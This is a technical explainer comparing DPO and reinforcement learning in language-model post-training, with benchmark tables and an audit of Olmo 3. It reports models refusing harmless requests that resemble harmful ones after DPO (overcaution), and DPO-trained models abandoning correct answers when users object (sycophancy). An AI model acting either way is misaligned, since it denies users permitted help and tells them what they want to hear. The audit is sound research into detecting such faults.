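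Xu and colleagues ran DPO after reinforcement learning, the reverse of the usual order. They took the prompts from the Olmo 3 Instruct data but discarded the responses and labels. For their offline dataset, 24 models with 0.5 billion to 675 billion parameters answered every prompt. Qwen3-235B scored each answer for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. They then paired the best and worst answers to each prompt, which gave about 246,000 pairs.

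Their online DPO used the same prompts, but the current policy generated the answers, 12 per prompt for the 8B model and eight for the 70B model. A smaller judge model scored the answers only for helpfulness. Each run made one pass over the prompts and finished in under 12 hours, though the 70B run needed 144 compute nodes.

The 8B model's online run took about 2.9 million scores, fewer than the offline dataset, which took about 25 million, four for each of its 6.2 million answers. However, a developer can reuse the offline dataset for other models, while each new model needs its own online run.

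The researchers compared the two methods on the 8B model's SFT checkpoint. They also tested reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, in which a program verifies whether a response meets the instructions or reaches the right answer:

| Training after SFT | IFEval | Multi-IF |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2 | 74.0 |
| Offline DPO | 80.0 | 77.2 |
| Online DPO | 86.1 | 81.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 85.8 | 83.0 |
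| Reinforcement learning, then online DPO | 89.6 | 84.5 |

Both tests check whether a model follows precise instructions, which should favour reinforcement learning, but online DPO came close to it using only an AI judge's assessments of helpfulness. Online DPO also did much better than offline DPO, though the source of the responses may not explain the whole gap, because the judges differed too. In the 70B model's recipe, the online stage also had a higher learning rate and no length normalisation.

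Online DPO alone did not work for the 70B model, which began to give short, brittle answers. Reinforcement learning had already cut its average response from 367 tokens to 253. The researchers therefore ran offline DPO first, which raised the average to 495 tokens, and then ran online DPO. The model may have learned to write fuller answers from other models' responses, as Zephyr probably did in Sun and colleagues' experiments, where the same order worked best.

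### DPO beside reinforcement learning with checkable rewards

| Model | Order of stages | Source of DPO pairs | Number of pairs | DPO rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | SFT, DPO | Recent Llama models, human labels | New batches each round | Six |
| Tülu 3 8B | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning | Its SFT model and others, AI judge | About 271,000 | One |
| Olmo 3 Think | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning | Two Qwen3 models, no judge | 200,000 | One |
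| Olmo 3 Instruct | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning | Other models, about half judged | About 260,000 | One |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO | Current policy, AI judge | About 243,000 | Online |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO | 24 other models, then current policy, AI judges | About 246,000, then 243,000 | One offline, then online |

In the recipes since Llama 3, DPO is one stage among several, and some developers leave it out. Ettinger and colleagues note that most earlier open reasoning models used only some of the three stages (SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning), and that OpenThoughts3 used only SFT. Their Olmo 3 RL-Zero goes straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, but they built it for research, not as an assistant.

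They also measured what DPO adds to reinforcement learning. On a subset of tests, the 7B Think model averaged 70.1 after SFT. Adding reinforcement learning alone raised this to 71.9, adding DPO alone raised it to 72.7, and adding DPO followed by reinforcement learning raised it to 74.1. Each figure comes from a single evaluation run, so the difference between DPO alone and reinforcement learning alone could be chance. The evidence for using both is stronger, because reinforcement learning from the DPO model also did at least as well as reinforcement learning from the SFT model on each of the three tests they tracked during training.

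One reason may be that DPO on another model's responses taught the Olmo model to solve new problems. After DPO, it solved more AIME problems at least once in up to 32 attempts. Tu and colleagues saw no such gain when they trained a model on pairs of its own solutions. A stronger model's responses can contain methods that the policy would hardly ever sample, and reinforcement learning can then make those methods more reliable.

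Reinforcement learning can make use of more computation than DPO on fixed pairs. Extending it from 750 to 2,300 steps raised the 32B Think model's scores from 72.5 to 78.1 on AIME 2025 and from 47.6 to 68.1 on IFBench, which tests how well a model follows unfamiliar instructions. Performance had not fully levelled off when the researchers ran out of computing time. DPO had stopped helping with some tasks after one pass over fewer than 100,000 pairs.

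The two stages also improve different things, as the scores of the Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct model show:

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| IFBench | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |

DPO produced most of one model's improvement in chat, and later reinforcement learning reversed some of it. Running DPO last avoids that loss. In the 70B Apertus model, reinforcement learning raised the AlpacaEval score from 22.6 to 25.9, and DPO then raised it to 59.4.

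On MATH-500, reinforcement learning improved the 8B model by 3.8 points and DPO improved it by another 7.2, although Xu and colleagues credit reinforcement learning with most of the progress in reasoning. The reinforcement learning run had lasted only 480 steps, and its scores were still rising. DPO also lowered the 70B model's score on BIG-Bench Hard from 75.2 to 66.7 and made both models much more likely to refuse harmless requests that resembled harmful ones.

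The Olmo and Apertus projects used different models and data, so these results don't establish which order is better. They do suggest that reinforcement learning suits tasks with answers that a program can check, while DPO suits tasks where a judge can only say which answer is better.

### OffSeeker: a research agent without online reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning costs more when the model has to use external tools during training. A research agent searches the web, reads pages and combines what it finds, so every sampled attempt requires paid searches. *OffSeeker* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports spending about $350 on searches in 50 steps of GRPO, with each step taking 20 to 30 minutes.

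They asked whether SFT and offline DPO could replace this stage. They first ran SFT on Qwen3-8B with 33,000 filtered records of other models solving research tasks. The SFT model then attempted each task several times, and a strong language model scored the attempts. They paired the two best attempts with the two worst, which gave up to four pairs per task and about 21,000 in total. The dataset was offline, but its pairs were on-policy at the start of DPO training, as in the original DPO recipe.

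| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | WebExplorer-8B, trained with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 47.6 | 51.5 | 47.6 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 24.2 | 26.6 | 31.8 |
| BrowseComp | 10.6 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.7 | 13.8 | 12.4 |
| XBench-DeepSearch | 48.0 | 49.0 | 53.0 |
| WebWalkerQA | 60.0 | 61.7 | 58.0 |

DPO improved scores on all six benchmarks, by 2.2 points on average. OffSeeker, which was trained offline, is competitive with WebExplorer, a similar-sized agent trained online, and each leads on three benchmarks. However, most of OffSeeker's ability came from SFT, and the DPO gain on each benchmark is small. GAIA's text-only version has 103 questions, so the gain there is four questions. In a separate test of context length, OffSeeker scored 56.3 on GAIA. If the other settings were the same, its scores vary between runs by more than DPO improved them.

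The paper's title makes the modest and probably correct claim that online reinforcement learning "is not all you need", but this doesn't mean that offline training is as good. On BrowseComp-ZH, the score of one larger agent in the paper's comparison, WebSailor-v2, rose from 28.3 after SFT to 44.1 after reinforcement learning. The score of another, DeepDive-9B, fell from 15.7 to 15.1. The benefit of online training evidently depends on how well the developer does it.

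Zhou and colleagues put the search cost of offline training at zero, but this leaves out the cost of collecting the data. They assume a price of $1 per 1,000 searches, and their synthetic tasks take 11.2 tool calls on average. If every call were a search, the 33,000 SFT records alone would have cost about $370, excluding the attempts they filtered out and those they sampled for DPO. Offline training saves money because other developers can reuse the data without paying for the searches again.

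### An audit of Olmo 3

A developer's benchmarks can miss changes that nobody thought to measure. Blank and colleagues tested the Olmo 3 7B Instruct model for sycophantic agreement, the tendency to abandon a correct answer because the user objects. They could examine each stage of training separately because the Allen Institute for AI published the intermediate models and the data.

The researchers used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly at first. They then challenged each answer with one of 11 objections, ranging from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Correct yourself immediately." Each model's score is the share of cases in which it switched to a wrong answer, averaged over the objections.

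The SFT model gave in 12% of the time, and the DPO model 32%. The rate stayed about the same through reinforcement learning, so the released model still had the fault.

Training on the delta-learning pairs alone raised the rate to 35%, slightly above the full mixture's rate. Training on the judged pairs alone produced less than half of the increase, as did SFT on just the chosen responses. Six other losses that contrast chosen and rejected responses raised the rate at least as much as DPO. The contrast between the two response writers therefore seemed to matter more than the chosen responses alone.

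Blank and colleagues explain this, in line with Pan and colleagues' formula, by the log-ratio of the two writers' probabilities. For a behaviour that the writer of the chosen responses shows at a rate $s_C$ and the writer of the rejected ones at a rate $s_R$, they approximate this log-ratio by

$$\ln\frac{s_C}{s_R}$$

Qwen3 32B gave in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B, so the value for the Olmo 3 pairs is the natural log of 22.5, or about 3.1. The value would be zero if both models gave in at the same rate, and −3.1 if the labels were reversed.

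To test the prediction, the researchers trained 15 models on the same prompts with responses from different pairs of teachers. Both teachers in each pair came from the same family (Qwen3, OLMo 2 or Llama 3). The log-ratio of the teachers' rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. When they kept the original Olmo 3 pairs and reversed the labels, the rate fell to 0.6%, far below that of the SFT model.

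The reversal is strong evidence that the direction of the contrast caused the change. The correlation is harder to interpret because larger models in a family tend to be both more capable and more sycophantic, so the log-ratio may partly reflect the difference in general ability. Some of the objections are also instructions, and a model that has learned to follow instructions more closely could change its answer for that reason.

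A second family of models gave similar results. The official Tülu 3 model became slightly less sycophantic during DPO. But when the researchers kept its DPO prompts and replaced the responses with ones from Qwen3 32B and 0.6B, the rate of sycophancy more than doubled. All the students in the study had 7 or 8 billion parameters and took the same kind of test, so the effect may differ in larger models or in ordinary conversation.

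### Why no single example showed the fault

A reviewer would not recognise anything in the training data as the cause. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and a text search found 11 in which the user corrected a fact. In most of those, the user asked the model to add something it had missed, and both responses added it.

The chosen responses were not more agreeable in general either. An AI judge found agreement with the user's stated view in 5.9% of the chosen responses and 6.4% of the rejected ones. When exactly one of the two responses accepted a false claim by the user, it was the chosen response only 10.6% of the time, so the data appeared to favour correcting the user.

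The remaining explanation is that many pairs each carried a very small part of the signal. Suppose a habit of phrasing that goes along with giving in to users appears in 51% of the chosen responses and 49% of the rejected ones. Nobody could notice it by reading a few pairs. Across 125,000 pairs, it would appear in about 2,500 more chosen responses than rejected ones, ten times the typical variation due to chance. Training adds up the gradients of all the pairs, so it can pick up this difference, and the network can carry it over to conversations unlike any in the data. Blank and colleagues did not identify the features involved, so this explanation is inferred from what failed to remove the behaviour.

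They tried two ways of finding the responsible examples. The first measured how DPO changed the model's internal activity and looked for pairs that pushed the activity in the same direction. This method had removed most of a different fault in earlier work, but here, filtering out as many as 60,000 pairs had little effect. The second measured how a system prompt describing sycophancy changed a model's probabilities, and used this to select the 25,000 pairs predicted to increase sycophancy most. Training on these pairs raised the rate by less than 3 percentage points more than training on 25,000 random pairs, and at Olmo 3's own settings the choice of pairs made no difference.

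The amount of data mattered more than which examples it contained. The rate rose steadily with the number of random delta-learning pairs, and about 75,000 were enough to match the released DPO model. The trained model's ability to rank chosen responses above rejected ones grew similarly. A developer can't easily avoid the fault by stopping training early, because many of the intended gains come from the same pairs.

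### Choosing the response writers

Inspecting individual pairs is therefore not enough when two fixed models write all the responses. A developer should also test both models for unwanted behaviour, including behaviour unrelated to the prompts. If the model that writes the chosen responses shows such behaviour much more often than the other, DPO may pass it on to the trained model. DPO may also pass on any other trait that differs between the two models, though Blank and colleagues measured only sycophancy.

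They recommend using writers with similar levels of sycophancy, and suggest that having a judge choose from a large pool is a practical way to do this. This may reduce performance somewhat. In Ettinger and colleagues' development tests, training on judged pairs alone gave a score 3 points lower than training on the mixture with delta learning.

A large pool of models doesn't guarantee balance either. Of the 24 models that wrote the offline pairs for Apertus 1.5, Qwen models supplied 76% of the chosen responses and 14% of the rejected ones. Someone who picked the Qwen response whenever a pair contained exactly one, and guessed otherwise, would identify the chosen response in about 81% of pairs. The judge was a Qwen model that had also written more than a fifth of the chosen responses, so Xu and colleagues say they can't rule out that it favoured its own responses. Always pairing the best answer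 with the worst makes this concentration more likely, because the same few models tend to rank highest and the same few lowest. A developer can check for it by counting how often each model wrote the chosen and the rejected response, and weighting the models' measured rates of unwanted behaviour by those counts.

The same model writes both responses in an on-policy pair, so the log-ratio is zero unless the labeller favours agreement. Blank and colleagues did not test whether the fault disappears when a model is trained only on on-policy pairs. Whatever the source of the pairs, the surest check is to test the model for such behaviour before and after DPO, as their audit did, because a fault spread across a whole dataset shows only in the trained model.
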